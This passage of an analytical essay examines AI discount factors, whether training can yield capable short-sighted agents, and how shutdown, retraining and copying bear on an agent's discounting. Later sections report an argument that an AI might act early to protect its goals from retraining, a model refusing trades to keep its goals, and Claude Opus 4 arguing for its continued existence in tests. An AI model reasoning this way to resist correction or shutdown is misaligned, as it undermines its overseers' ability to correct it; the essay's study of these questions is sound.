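Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 learns that engineers have removed every danger to it and to its rewards. Its γ should rise to 1 if it discounted only because of a 1 percent hazard, but stay at 0.99 if it had a pure time preference.

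When an agent discounts for both reasons, changing the hazard is informative only if the experimenter knows the level at which it ends up. Agents A and B both discounted at 0.05 a year, but 0.02 of A's rate was pure time preference and B had none. If the experimenter lowers each agent's hazard by 0.02, both rates fall to 0.03 and the agents remain indistinguishable. If the experimenter instead sets both hazards to 0.001, A's rate is 0.021 and B's is 0.001, so the agents can be told apart.

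Subtracting a known hazard from the total discount rate can still give the wrong answer if the agent misjudges risk. Chakraborty et al., in *Behavior under Risk and over Time*, write the weight of a later outcome as a pure time weight multiplied by g(p), where p is the chance of surviving until then and g is a function that may overweight or underweight probabilities. Suppose g(p) is the square root of p, so that the agent discounts for a hazard at half its actual rate. With a δ of 2 percent and a hazard of 4 percent, the agent discounts at 4 percent in total. An experimenter who subtracts the hazard would wrongly conclude that the agent has no pure time preference. Testing at zero hazard avoids this error, because p is then 1 and g(1) is 1.

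Changing the hazard can also reveal differences that do not appear when the hazard is fixed. Bommier (2007) compared a standard economic model, in which people have a pure time preference, with one in which they have none but dislike risk to their lifetime wellbeing as a whole. The second model could reproduce all the predictions of the first for any given pattern of mortality, but their predictions differed radically for changes in mortality. This supports the test but also complicates it, because an agent with no pure time preference need not respond to a new hazard as the simple sum δ + h predicts.

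Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer, who found that children chose delayed rewards more often after they had come to trust the person making the promise more. This shows that some of their discounting came from doubt, but not that the rest was pure time preference, because the children may still have had some doubts. Halevy suggests that adults in experiments may also treat a delayed payment as risky, even when the experimenter describes it as certain, because they follow a rule of thumb learned from experience with broken promises.

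### Selling protection

The experimenter can also offer to reduce the hazard if the agent gives up some reward. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward at every step and has a γ of 0.99, so its future is worth 100 units. If all of its discounting comes from a 1 percent hazard, a device that halves the hazard doubles this value to 200, and the agent would give up as much as 100 units for it. An agent that believes it is safe and discounts by 1 percent per step purely from time preference would give up nothing.

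The type of protection matters, as it did with the stated hazard. Agents A and B each valued a steady benefit of one unit a year at 20 units. Both would give up at most 5 units to lower their hazard by 0.01, because that raises the value to 25. To halve the hazard, A would give up at most 8.6 units and B at most 20. To remove it completely, A would give up at most 30 units, and there is no limit to what B would give up.

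An agent might make the purchase because it values its own existence, apart from any later reward. The experimenter can rule out this motive by having the danger threaten the reward instead of the agent, for example by offering Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird a net that keeps the crows off the berries.

A critic can still attribute the purchase to preference alone. Perhaps the agent thinks it is perfectly safe, but cares 1 percent less about each further step if it has no device and only half a percent less if it has one. These preferences would be strange, but not obviously irrational. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses seven axioms of rational planning to derive a discount factor that can vary with the agent's situation and action. The factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

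But the critic's new description no longer attributes a pure time preference to the agent, because it gives two outcomes at the same delay different weights depending on whether the agent owns a device. The critic can still find some set of values that fits everything the agent does, as Savage's framework would lead us to expect. The purchase does, however, rule out the simpler claim that caring less about later outcomes fully explains the agent's behaviour.

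### Informing the agent about the outcome

Better information about a later reward should affect only an agent that was unsure how good the reward would be. Suppose three agents each give half weight to a reward ten years away. One has a pure time preference, one thinks it may not survive that long, and one is a patient but poor forecaster of the kind that Gabaix and Laibson describe, with a prior mean of zero. The reward is worth 10, but the forecaster values it at 5 on average. If all three receive a complete and credible description of the reward, the forecaster will value it at 10, while the other two will still value it at 5 because they already knew it was worth 10.

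The experimenter has to be careful about what the information covers. News that the reward is safe is also news about the hazard, so it would make the frightened agent more patient as well. Facts about a reward also would not correct the arithmetic mistakes that people make even in questions without a delay.

Some experiments vary how well subjects understand a reward without changing the reward. Gabaix and Laibson describe a study by Elsa Addessi and colleagues, who used tokens to represent future rewards. When each token stood for several rewards instead of one, capuchin monkeys and children chose less patiently, but adults did not. The delays and rewards were the same, so a pure time preference can't explain the difference. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that an agent will discount more heavily in areas it knows less about. Studies do find only weak correlations between people's discount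 rates in different areas of life. An agent with one δ for everything should discount more consistently across areas, unless other influences on its choices hide the pattern.

### Letting time pass

The remaining test applies to agents whose discount rate declines with delay. Suppose, as in a case Halevy discusses, that 20 percent of promises are worthless and the rest are completely reliable. An agent with no pure time preference would rather have $100 now than a promise of $110 in a year, which is worth $88 to it. If both payments are promises, due in ten and eleven years, the agent values them at $80 and $88 and prefers the later one. If the later promise still holds in year ten, the agent concludes that it is reliable, values the $110 in full and keeps waiting, although an observer might have predicted that it would switch to the $100.

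The same reasoning explains why an agent with Sozou's uncertain hazard, whose weights follow 1/(1 + kt), keeps to its plans. If it survives to time s, the weight it gives to an outcome after a further delay t is its original chance of surviving to s + t, divided by its original chance of surviving to s:

D(s + t)/D(s) = (1 + ks)/(1 + ks + kt)
= 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + ks)

The agent has divided all its original weights by the same number, D(s), so the ranking of its options stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) reaches the same k′ by updating the agent's beliefs about the hazard directly. A pure hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, uses the original k each time it chooses.

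Skalse and Abate give an example in which the source of an agent's discounting changes what it does. Joining a gym costs 1 unit, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit another step later is 30. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. After joining, a pure hyperbolic discounter values exercise at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and doesn't exercise. If the agent's discounting had come from an uncertain hazard, surviving the first step would have lowered k to 1/2. It would then value exercise at −16 + 30/1.5 = 4 and would exercise.

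Halevy proves more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly will keep its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever pattern its hazard follows. So if such an agent's answers look hyperbolic but it never abandons a plan, the decline in its discount rate must come from its beliefs. Its δ could still be zero or 10 percent. Observing the agent over time also cannot show whether a γ of 0.99 reflects time preference or hazard, because an agent with a constant δ and one with a known constant hazard both keep their plans.

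Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments that separated time consistency from two other properties of people's choices, stationarity and invariance. People with stationary preferences don't change their ranking of two delayed rewards when both are delayed further by the same amount. *Time consistency and stationarity* explains invariance as a rule about choices made on different dates. If someone with invariant preferences prefers one reward in three days to another in five, then next month they will still prefer the first in three days to the second in five. A pure hyperbolic discounter satisfies invariance but is neither stationary nor time-consistent. An agent that is uncertain about its hazard rate is time-consistent but neither stationary nor invariant, because it becomes more patient as it survives.

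At least half of Halevy's subjects were time-consistent, and about a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences. An uncertain hazard would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the subjects' circumstances. About half of the subjects who changed their plans had stationary preferences, so a special attraction to immediate rewards can't explain why they changed them.

Plans can also change because the agent learns something. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth did so when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a consistent person could behave like this. Suppose that someone prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on 80 percent of days, but feels overfull on the other 20 percent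 and prefers the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units on average, so they choose it, but four times out of five they will switch on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for a broad class of preferences, changed choices rule out time consistency only if a person who prefers one option in advance is certain to prefer the other later. Such complete reversals are rare in real data. Willingness to accept a commitment is better evidence, because a time-consistent person has no reason to give up options. But the number of people who accept commitments may be higher or lower than the number who are time-inconsistent.

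A hyperbolic discounter that foresaw its own behaviour at the gym would pay up to 1 unit for a contract forcing it to exercise, since the plan is worth 1 to it and staying away is worth nothing. Gabaix and Laibson's poor forecasters, who expect to be better informed later, will refuse such contracts, as will a hyperbolic discounter that wrongly expects to keep its plans. In experiments, people show only a weak taste for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it. Accepting a commitment is therefore evidence that the agent's present and future preferences conflict, but refusing one is compatible with almost every explanation of discounting.

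### Agents with no clear line between belief and value

All of these tests require the experimenter to control what the agent believes while its other beliefs stay the same, and both are hard to ensure. An offer of protection may suggest a danger that the agent had not considered, and an elaborate guarantee may make it suspicious. An experimenter can write a hazard into a language model's instructions, but the model may not believe in it. The experimenter can also ask the agent how likely it thinks each outcome is, as Takahashi and colleagues asked their students, but the answers are useful only if the agent knows its own beliefs and reports them honestly.

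Researchers can examine a machine's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If its designers gave it one component that estimates its chance of survival and another that assigns a value to each date, anyone who can read the program can see which one produces the discounting. A network that has learned everything from reward may have no such components. It may have learned only that some actions are better than others, with danger and delay both affecting how it ranks them.

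If behaviour cannot separate preference from belief, there may be no fact about which part of an agent's discounting reflects its values. Some philosophical views make the distinction unclear even for ideal agents. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, an essay on an internet forum, treats probabilities as weights that an agent puts on possible histories of the world. These weights are usually interpreted as beliefs about which history is real, but another interpretation is that every history is real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. On the second interpretation, an agent's fear of a hazard is itself a kind of preference. But the weights would still change when the agent saw evidence of danger, whereas a pure time preference would not. Knowing which weights respond to evidence is enough to predict how greater capability will change an agent's discounting, whether we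 call those weights beliefs or preferences.

It is hard to say whether the agent that Fedus and colleagues trained to choose between paths has a preference or a belief. It learned in a world without danger, so it never had a hazard to estimate, and it had no way of being told that a hazard had changed. It would go on discounting in complete safety, as an agent with a pure time preference would. But its designers chose the discount function to prepare it for danger, so we could also say that it acts on their belief about the danger. On either description, a better estimate of the danger would not make the agent more patient unless someone rebuilt it to use one.

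## Whether training can produce a capable agent that cares little about later outcomes

A designer who writes an agent's goal by hand can make the agent as impatient as they like, and that possibility is enough for the arguments for orthogonality. The developers of a large neural network instead choose its data, rewards and training method, and whatever goals it has come out of training. Applied to time preference, the orthogonality thesis can therefore mean either that a capable agent with a steep pure time preference could exist or, more strongly, that the methods people use to build agents could plausibly produce one. In the comments on an essay about AI risk, two people agreed on the weaker claim and argued about the stronger one.

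### One paperclip now or a hundred in a minute

One commenter hoped to make advanced AI safer by making it short-sighted. An agent that never gave up reward now for reward later would have no motive to resist being switched off, or to deceive its makers for later advantage. The commenter imagined a machine that always prefers one paperclip now to 100 a minute later. Such a machine values an outcome a minute away less than 0.01 times as much as an immediate one. If it acts once a second, any discount factor γ below about 0.926 is enough to produce this preference.

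The opponent replied that such an agent was possible but "very unnatural", for roughly these reasons:

1. Even a short-sighted agent has to model the world. To handle a rock for the next second, it will treat the rock as a solid, lasting object, and that model works just as well for next year.
2. Planning skill carries over in the same way. The thinking that makes things happen soon also makes things happen later, and parts of the agent may begin to pursue long-range ends of their own.
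3. Nobody knows how to separate caring about the long term from thinking about it. If someone searched for programs that think about the long term, the first thousand they found would care about it too.
4. So training an agent on a short-sighted objective would not reliably make it short-sighted.

The opponent added that a short-sighted agent would have no drive to gather resources or protect itself for later, so making one must be at least as hard as making an agent without those drives. The inference is valid, but it doesn't establish how hard either task is. Someone else pointed out that many smart people are short-sighted, but this is weak evidence because much of their impatience may come from uncertainty or poor forecasting.

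*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical counterpart to the claim about rocks. It concerns agents that are given a goal, such as reaching a series of states in order. If an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to n stages, an observer can work out the agent's model of the world from its choices. If an action has a 50 percent chance of some result, the observer's estimate of that chance will be off by at most 11 percentage points when n is 51, and by at most 3 when n is 501.

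They also proved that this fails for an agent that is only good at immediate goals. Even perfect choices by such an agent put no useful limit on the probabilities. A completely short-sighted agent therefore might contain the lasting model of the rock that the opponent expected, but it doesn't have to.

The far-sighted agents must have such a model, but in this set-up the goal is a separate input. The same agent will try to achieve something at the next step or at any later time, depending on the goal it is given. It can know the distant consequences of its actions without caring about them. The theorem doesn't establish what an agent would want if nobody gave it a goal.

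### Whether thinking and caring come apart in practice

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that some agents trained only on nearby goals also succeed at distant ones, which gives some support to the claim that planning skill carries over to longer horizons. A designer who wants long-range competence may therefore not need to reward it directly.

Training an agent to be capable may not make it care about the long term. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only the reward for their next step, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Part of that reward was an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. The agents could still do useful multi-step work, but training gave them no incentive to set up later rewards for themselves. In one simple environment, giving the agent a longer optimisation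 horizon changed the strategy it learned, even though the rewards stayed the same.

A critic can reply that this only moves the long-range thinking to the overseer. The Go program AlphaGo once baffled top players with a move that turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent relying on human foresight would struggle to find a move like that. This partly supports another participant in the forum argument, who objected that a short-sighted AI would be weaker and asked what important task it could perform.

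Researchers can also adjust a model after it has been trained. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a pattern of activity in a language model that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model's choices about money more or less patient. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also reports shifts in both directions. Moderate adjustment improved one measure of planning, whereas we might expect any adjustment to damage planning if caring about later outcomes were inseparable from thinking about them. The two seem to be connected, but they can be changed without badly damaging the model.

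### Whether the world sets a rational discount rate

Another participant thought that a rational agent's discount rate should match a real-world rate, perhaps the rate at which paperclips decay or the real rate of interest. Decay is a hazard, so its rate adds to an agent's pure time preference δ rather than replacing it.

Interest rates affect what an impatient agent does, but they don't give it a reason to change δ. Suppose a paperclip maximiser with a δ of 5 percent can borrow at 2 percent. An extra clip today is worth 1 to it, and the 1.02 clips it must repay next year are worth only 0.97 to it now, so it borrows as much as it can. A person with the same δ would stop earlier, because each extra pound spent today is worth less to them than the one before. They would stop when the rate at which they were willing to trade spending now for spending next year matched the interest rate. Borrowing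 would change their spending but leave their δ at 5 percent.

### Impatience learned from danger

The opponent expected training to produce long-term concern even when designers wanted short-sighted agents. Training might also have the opposite effect. An agent trained to discount later outcomes because of danger might develop a preference for earlier ones that remains after the danger has passed.

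Evolution may have produced animals that care little about later outcomes, if Dasgupta and Maskin are right that animals inherit urges suited to the average situation their ancestors faced. Suppose a bird's ancestors lost uneaten food to rivals at a steady 5 percent an hour. Some birds might have estimated this risk, while others had a fixed preference for eating soon, equivalent to discounting at 5 percent an hour. Both kinds would have behaved alike, so selection would have favoured them equally. If the rivals later disappeared, only the birds with the fixed preference would still discount at that rate.

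The animal's time preference should only account for the danger it can't detect. A bird that had the full 5 percent time preference and also reacted to the rivals it saw would count the same danger twice. It would discount at 10 percent and eat too early, so selection would weaken the preference.

Pure time preference is most likely to develop when the level of danger never varies in training. An agent that always faces the same hidden hazard gains nothing by estimating it and may learn a fixed habit of favoring earlier rewards. If the agent instead trains in many worlds where the level of danger visibly varies, it does better by learning to estimate the danger.

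More training would not necessarily correct a preference for early reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied agents that learned the wrong goal because it earned as much as the right one in most training levels. When levels that rewarded the two goals differently were rare, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most methods that sought those levels out. The experiment was not about time preference, but an agent that prefers early reward and one that correctly estimates a constant hazard would similarly earn the same reward while the hazard stayed constant.

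Evolution also provides a counterexample, since it evidently shows that a process with a limited horizon can produce minds that care about what happens after it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that evolution has run for only a few billion years. It can't have selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people try to influence what happens then.

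### What a discount factor teaches

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ affects which behaviour training strengthens. But the trained network need not contain γ in any form, and the agent need not prefer early rewards to late ones.

Often you could not tell from an agent's behaviour which discount factor γ its designers used. Suppose one method of solving a problem always works and takes three steps, and another takes two steps but works 90 percent of the time. If the reward comes at the last step, the methods are worth γ² and 0.9γ. The reliable method is better whenever γ is above 0.9, so 0.95 and 0.999 favour the same behaviour. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for tasks that end in success or failure, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, every γ close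 enough to 1 favours the policies that take the fewest steps among those that succeed most often.

Researchers tested discounting on language models that write out their reasoning before answering maths problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number below 1, for each token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. Another's fell from 125 to 109, and its accuracy stayed at 81 percent. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy fell slightly, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

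These models learned to be brief, but a model could learn that and still value a reward next year as highly as one today. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty for each token has an equivalent effect in this setting.

In another experiment, a lower γ did produce something closer to short-sightedness. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that cutting a model's γ for correct answers from 1 to 0.99 made it give up more quickly on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. With the lower γ, the model scored 47.9 percent on a maths test, compared with 57.8 percent at a γ of 1 and 50.4 percent before any reinforcement learning.

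The two experiments used γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues used it to shrink a single reward for the whole response, so early and late tokens received equal credit. In the other experiment, tokens further from the end received less of the reward. At a γ of 0.99, a useful step a thousand tokens before the answer received about 0.00004 of the reward, so the model learned very little from it. The resulting model was less capable, and what looked like impatience may have been a lack of skill at long arguments. This fits the concern that training an agent to be short-sighted can prevent it from becoming capable.

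A low γ doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In a game from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), an agent could either defect or cooperate, and cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. The experimenters set γ to zero, so the agent should always have defected. But one common algorithm cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs. It learned from the average reward that followed each action, and because it usually repeated its last action, the rounds in which it cooperated usually included the point from having cooperated the round before. Cooperating therefore seemed about as rewarding as defecting. The agent looked more patient than its γ implied, although it had no concern for the next round.

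### Goals that outlast the episode

Many language models have been trained without discounting. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the standard methods of training on human feedback had not used it. Such a model's horizon is limited by the episode, which is the stretch of activity whose consequences can affect its training.

*Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes or over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. *Scheming AIs* suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether it gets solved later. But training will penalise the model if it spends those five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem.

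Even if a model learns to care little about later outcomes, it may not measure delay in calendar time. It might count steps, tokens or clicks, so the same learned preference could look reckless in one job and fairly patient in another. If the model discounts by 1 percent per step, an outcome loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which is just over a minute for an agent that acts every second and more than two months for one that acts once a day.

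Designers can try to remove long-term goals by offering the model more coins after the episode if it takes fewer now, and penalising it if it accepts. This works best before the model understands its training. Once it does, a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade to keep training from changing its goal, and its refusal would look like impatience.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

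No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the training horizon and then measured how much the agents valued later outcomes. Some varied the horizon but measured skills and habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents with short training horizons gave up too soon, and those with the longest horizons kept working on tasks they had already solved. On one task, doubling the horizon reduced successes from five to three in eight attempts and made runs 78 percent longer. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), training on more distant goals made agents worse at reaching nearby ones, especially agents that learned by imitation.

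A study could train many copies of one network in worlds that end at random. Half of the copies would face a constant, hidden 1 percent chance of the world ending at each step, and the rest a 0.1 percent chance. The researchers would then make the worlds safe, give the agents convincing evidence of this, and offer them choices between a reward now and a larger one 100 steps later. If training had turned the risk into a preference for earlier rewards, the two groups would give the later reward weights of about 0.37 and 0.90 relative to an immediate reward. If learning to plan further ahead also makes agents care more about later outcomes, both weights should approach 1 as the agents become better planners.

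The researchers would also need to test whether the impatient agents could plan, by giving them a goal 100 steps away. An agent that reached it reliably, understood that it was safe, and still gave its own later reward a weight of 0.37 would be thinking about the long term without caring much about it. One such agent would show that training can produce this combination. The opponent's claim was about the first thousand programs anyone would find, so testing it would require counting how many of the capable agents turned out this way.

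## Whether greater capability always reduces discounting for risk

Researchers can make a training world safe for an agent and tell the agent that it is safe. Outside the laboratory, an agent has to discover and handle dangers itself. The separation thesis and the view that discounting comes only from risk and poor forecasting both rest on the assumption that a more capable agent will do this better and therefore discount less. Only some of the skills that make up capability reduce discounting in this way.

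An agent that becomes better at judging how good a later outcome will be does less of the as-if discounting that Gabaix and Laibson trace to noisy forecasts. An agent that gains power over threats can lower its hazard rate h. But an agent that only learns how large a threat is, and can do nothing about it, will not discount less on average.

The ability to reduce a threat lowers an agent's discounting for risk only if the agent thinks the ability worth using. Suppose agents A and B each receive one unit a year, face a hazard of 3 percent a year, and can give up 40 units to cut that hazard to 0.1 percent. B has no pure time preference and will make the trade. A has a pure time preference of 2 percent a year, so it will refuse and its hazard will stay at 3 percent.

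### Learning the odds

Suppose an agent with no pure time preference gives itself a 50 percent chance of surviving ten years. It then learns the true figure, which is either 20 percent or 80 percent. If it's 20 percent, the agent rightly discounts more than before.

Before it finds out, the agent must consider the two answers equally likely. If q is the probability of the bad news, then 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) must equal 0.5, so q is one half. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that the average of the probabilities an agent might hold after seeing some evidence must equal the probability it holds now, so an agent that is sure an investigation would reassure it should already be reassured.

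| | Before learning | Learns 20% | Learns 80% | Average after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an outcome in ten years | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Equivalent constant annual discount rate | 6.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% | 9.2% |

The average weight stays the same, but the average discount rate goes up. The rate depends on the logarithm of the weight, so a fall in the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 increases the rate more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces it. A researcher who tracked the discount rates of many such agents would see the agents become less patient on average as they became better informed.

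The information is still useful. If the agent can have 4 units now or 10 in ten years and knows nothing more, it will wait, since the later reward is worth 5 to it. If it learns the odds first, it will take the 4 units when the odds are bad and wait for a reward worth 8 when they are good, for an average of 6. Knowing the odds is therefore worth one unit to the agent, even though it makes the agent choose the earlier reward half the time. Knowledge can also lead to control, as when a doctor who identifies a disease can then treat it, but the treatment lowers the hazard, not the diagnosis.

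Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal neurological disorder, provides a human example. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found that among people who started with the same risk of the disease, those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training. The estimated effect on college attendance was roughly proportional, with a 10 percent shorter life expectancy leading to about 10 percent less attendance. Someone who expects to die young has fewer years to benefit from a degree, so they could choose less education without caring any less about the future.

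The averaging rule uses the agent's own starting beliefs, which may be wrong. NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a summary of related research, reports that untested people put their risk of Huntington disease far below the true figure. If they all learned the truth, their estimates of their own life expectancy would fall on average. Better knowledge will likewise tend to make an overconfident agent discount more.

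### Retraining, replacement and retirement

An AI system can lose its influence over later outcomes without being destroyed. If developers retrain a system to pursue staples instead of paperclips, it survives but stops working towards paperclips, so retraining threatens its original goal much as destruction would.

An essay on an internet forum gives several reasons why an AI's goals may not last. Training may alter them as a side effect, and developers may change them on purpose. The company may also abandon the system because it has a better one or new leadership, and the whole industry could run into trouble. The author guesses that training is the largest of these risks, and infers that an AI could have reason to act before it was fully ready.

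One commenter objected that an AI was very unlikely to have a fixed goal, and so would not worry much about its goals changing. Another doubted that the first dangerous systems would be rational about whether to wait, since a system could be good at modelling the world but poor at reasoning about its own future values if its training had never rewarded such reasoning. The reply was that any system with a real chance of taking over would probably be fairly rational overall. A third commenter thought an AI would be more likely to pursue its goals by less drastic means, including some that involved admitting its values differed from other people's. The author also accepted that a small change of goal might be a tolerable loss.

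Knowing that a system has a reason to discount for shutdown is therefore not enough to predict what it would do about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that inferring a threat to human existence from an AI's incentive to avoid shutdown requires substantial further assumptions and evidence.

A system can discount more heavily after becoming better informed about risk. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a model in which a chance p of shutdown at each step turns a discount factor of γ into an effective factor of γ(1 − p). If γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01, the effective factor is 0.9801, and a reward of one unit per step is worth about 50 units in total, compared with 100 if there were no risk of shutdown. If the system then learns that p is really 0.05, the total falls to about 17, even though γ has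 not changed.

In practice, models aren't retired at a constant rate. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public schedule for the company's Claude language models, Claude Opus 4.1 was dated August 2025 and retired in August 2026. Claude Opus 3, an earlier and less capable model, lasted about 22 months. The company promises at least 60 days' notice, and most of the models now in service have a guaranteed period of about a year. A model with this information would have little reason to discount a six-month project for the risk of retirement, but good reason to discount a project that needed it for three years. A model that had assumed it would run indefinitely would discount the longer project more after reading the schedule.

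Opus 4.1 was more capable than Opus 3 but did not stay in service longer, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, so how long a model stays in service depends partly on how good its successors are. If every system in an industry improves at the same pace, none becomes less likely to be replaced. Retraining can pose a greater risk, because the process that makes a system more capable may also change its goals.

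How much a system loses by being replaced depends on what it wants and what its successor will do. A system that wants a disease eradicated loses very little if the next one will work on it just as well. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement would not share its values. We would expect this from a system concerned about its goals, but Claude Opus 4 might also have cared somewhat about its own survival, since it sometimes objected to being replaced in other cases too.

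### Copies and the risks they share

Software is easy to copy, so an AI system can reduce its hazard in a way that animals can't. Suppose each copy of a system has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving ten years. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. But if there is also a 10 percent chance of an event that destroys every copy, the chance that at least one survives falls to just under 90 percent, and adding copies cannot raise it above 90.

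*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes the same distinction for human beings. In its model, humanity has a chance M of becoming extinct in each period, and if it survives, each individual has a chance m of dying. Nobody in the model has a pure time preference. A selfish person has a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would end their enjoyment. Someone who cares equally about every member of a family whose numbers stay constant has a discount factor of 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

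Suppose m is 1 percent a year and M is 0.1 percent. The selfish person gives an outcome a century away a weight of 0.33, while the person who cares about the whole family gives it 0.90. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene", for which a child is an imperfect replacement because it carries only about half the parent's genes. If a child counts as half a replacement in their formula, the weight is 0.55. A successor that shares only some of an AI system's goals would presumably also make up for only part of the loss, but these numbers come from a model of human families and shouldn't be applied to machines.

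Copies reduce discounting only for an agent that cares about what the copies will achieve. An agent that wants rewards for itself, and doesn't regard a copy as itself, is like the selfish person in the model. Copies also share more risks than relatives do. They may run in the same data centre, have the same security flaw or depend on the same company, and retiring an AI model removes all its copies from service at once.

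Backups protect against some of these events. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers learned in training that define a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Opus 3 as the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments, so it went out of service without being deleted. The backup would help less if the company closed, and a stored model can't influence anything unless someone runs it again.

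Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. Whether this holds depends on how much of the danger they can remove. For someone with no pure time preference, cutting a hazard from 2 percent to 1 percent a year adds 50 units to the value of a steady benefit of one unit a year, while cutting it from 5 percent to 4 percent adds only 5. But the greater the danger, the more valuable it is to remove it completely. Growiec and Prettner likewise make an exception for measures that people believe will succeed in lowering the risk.

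### Wanting resources sooner and outcomes later

A more capable agent can usually do more with money, computing power or raw materials, so it has a reason to want them early even if it faces no danger.

Suppose a patient paperclip maximiser can turn one unit of resources into one paperclip at any time. Someone offers it one unit now or two units in ten years. If it can earn 5 percent a year on its investments, a unit now will grow to 1.63 units, so it waits for the two. If it becomes skilled enough to earn 12 percent, a unit now will grow to 3.11 units, so it takes the early offer. Its discount rate for resources has risen from 5 to 12 percent, which an observer might mistake for impatience, but it still values a paperclip in ten years exactly as much as one today.

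The observer can learn more by watching what the agent does with the unit. The patient agent will invest it and make three paperclips in ten years rather than one now. An agent with the same investment opportunity but a pure time preference of 15 percent a year would value those later paperclips at only about 0.77 of a paperclip today, so it would make one immediately. Better investment opportunities make the patient agent hurry to collect resources but postpone using them.

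Experiments that measure patience by offering money can confuse these two things, but returns probably explain only a small part of the discounting they find. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which adults discounted at an average of about 33 percent a year, although the estimates were very uncertain. Models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent, which ought to be consistent with interest rates. For an agent that could double its resources every year, a discount rate of 33 percent on resources would look remarkably low.

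### What capability cannot remove

In chaotic systems, small errors in an observer's knowledge grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits how far ahead even an agent with unlimited intelligence can predict. If an error doubles every five days, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only five days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about fifty. No agent can measure the world perfectly, so some events will always be too far ahead to predict.

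The limit is harder to locate. Meteorologists have long thought that detailed weather forecasts could not be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts from an existing weather model to fit the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of forecasts, fitted over a longer period, some skill remained beyond 30 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find them in advance. The errors also still grew exponentially, doubling about every 5.8 days over much of the forecast.

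Some of the improvement may have come from making up for faults in the weather model. The adjusted starting conditions reduced errors by at most 21 percent in a second model. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) then found that adjusting the first model, without changing the starting conditions, improved the forecasts about as much. A better forecast therefore does not prove that the forecaster knows more about the present state of the atmosphere.

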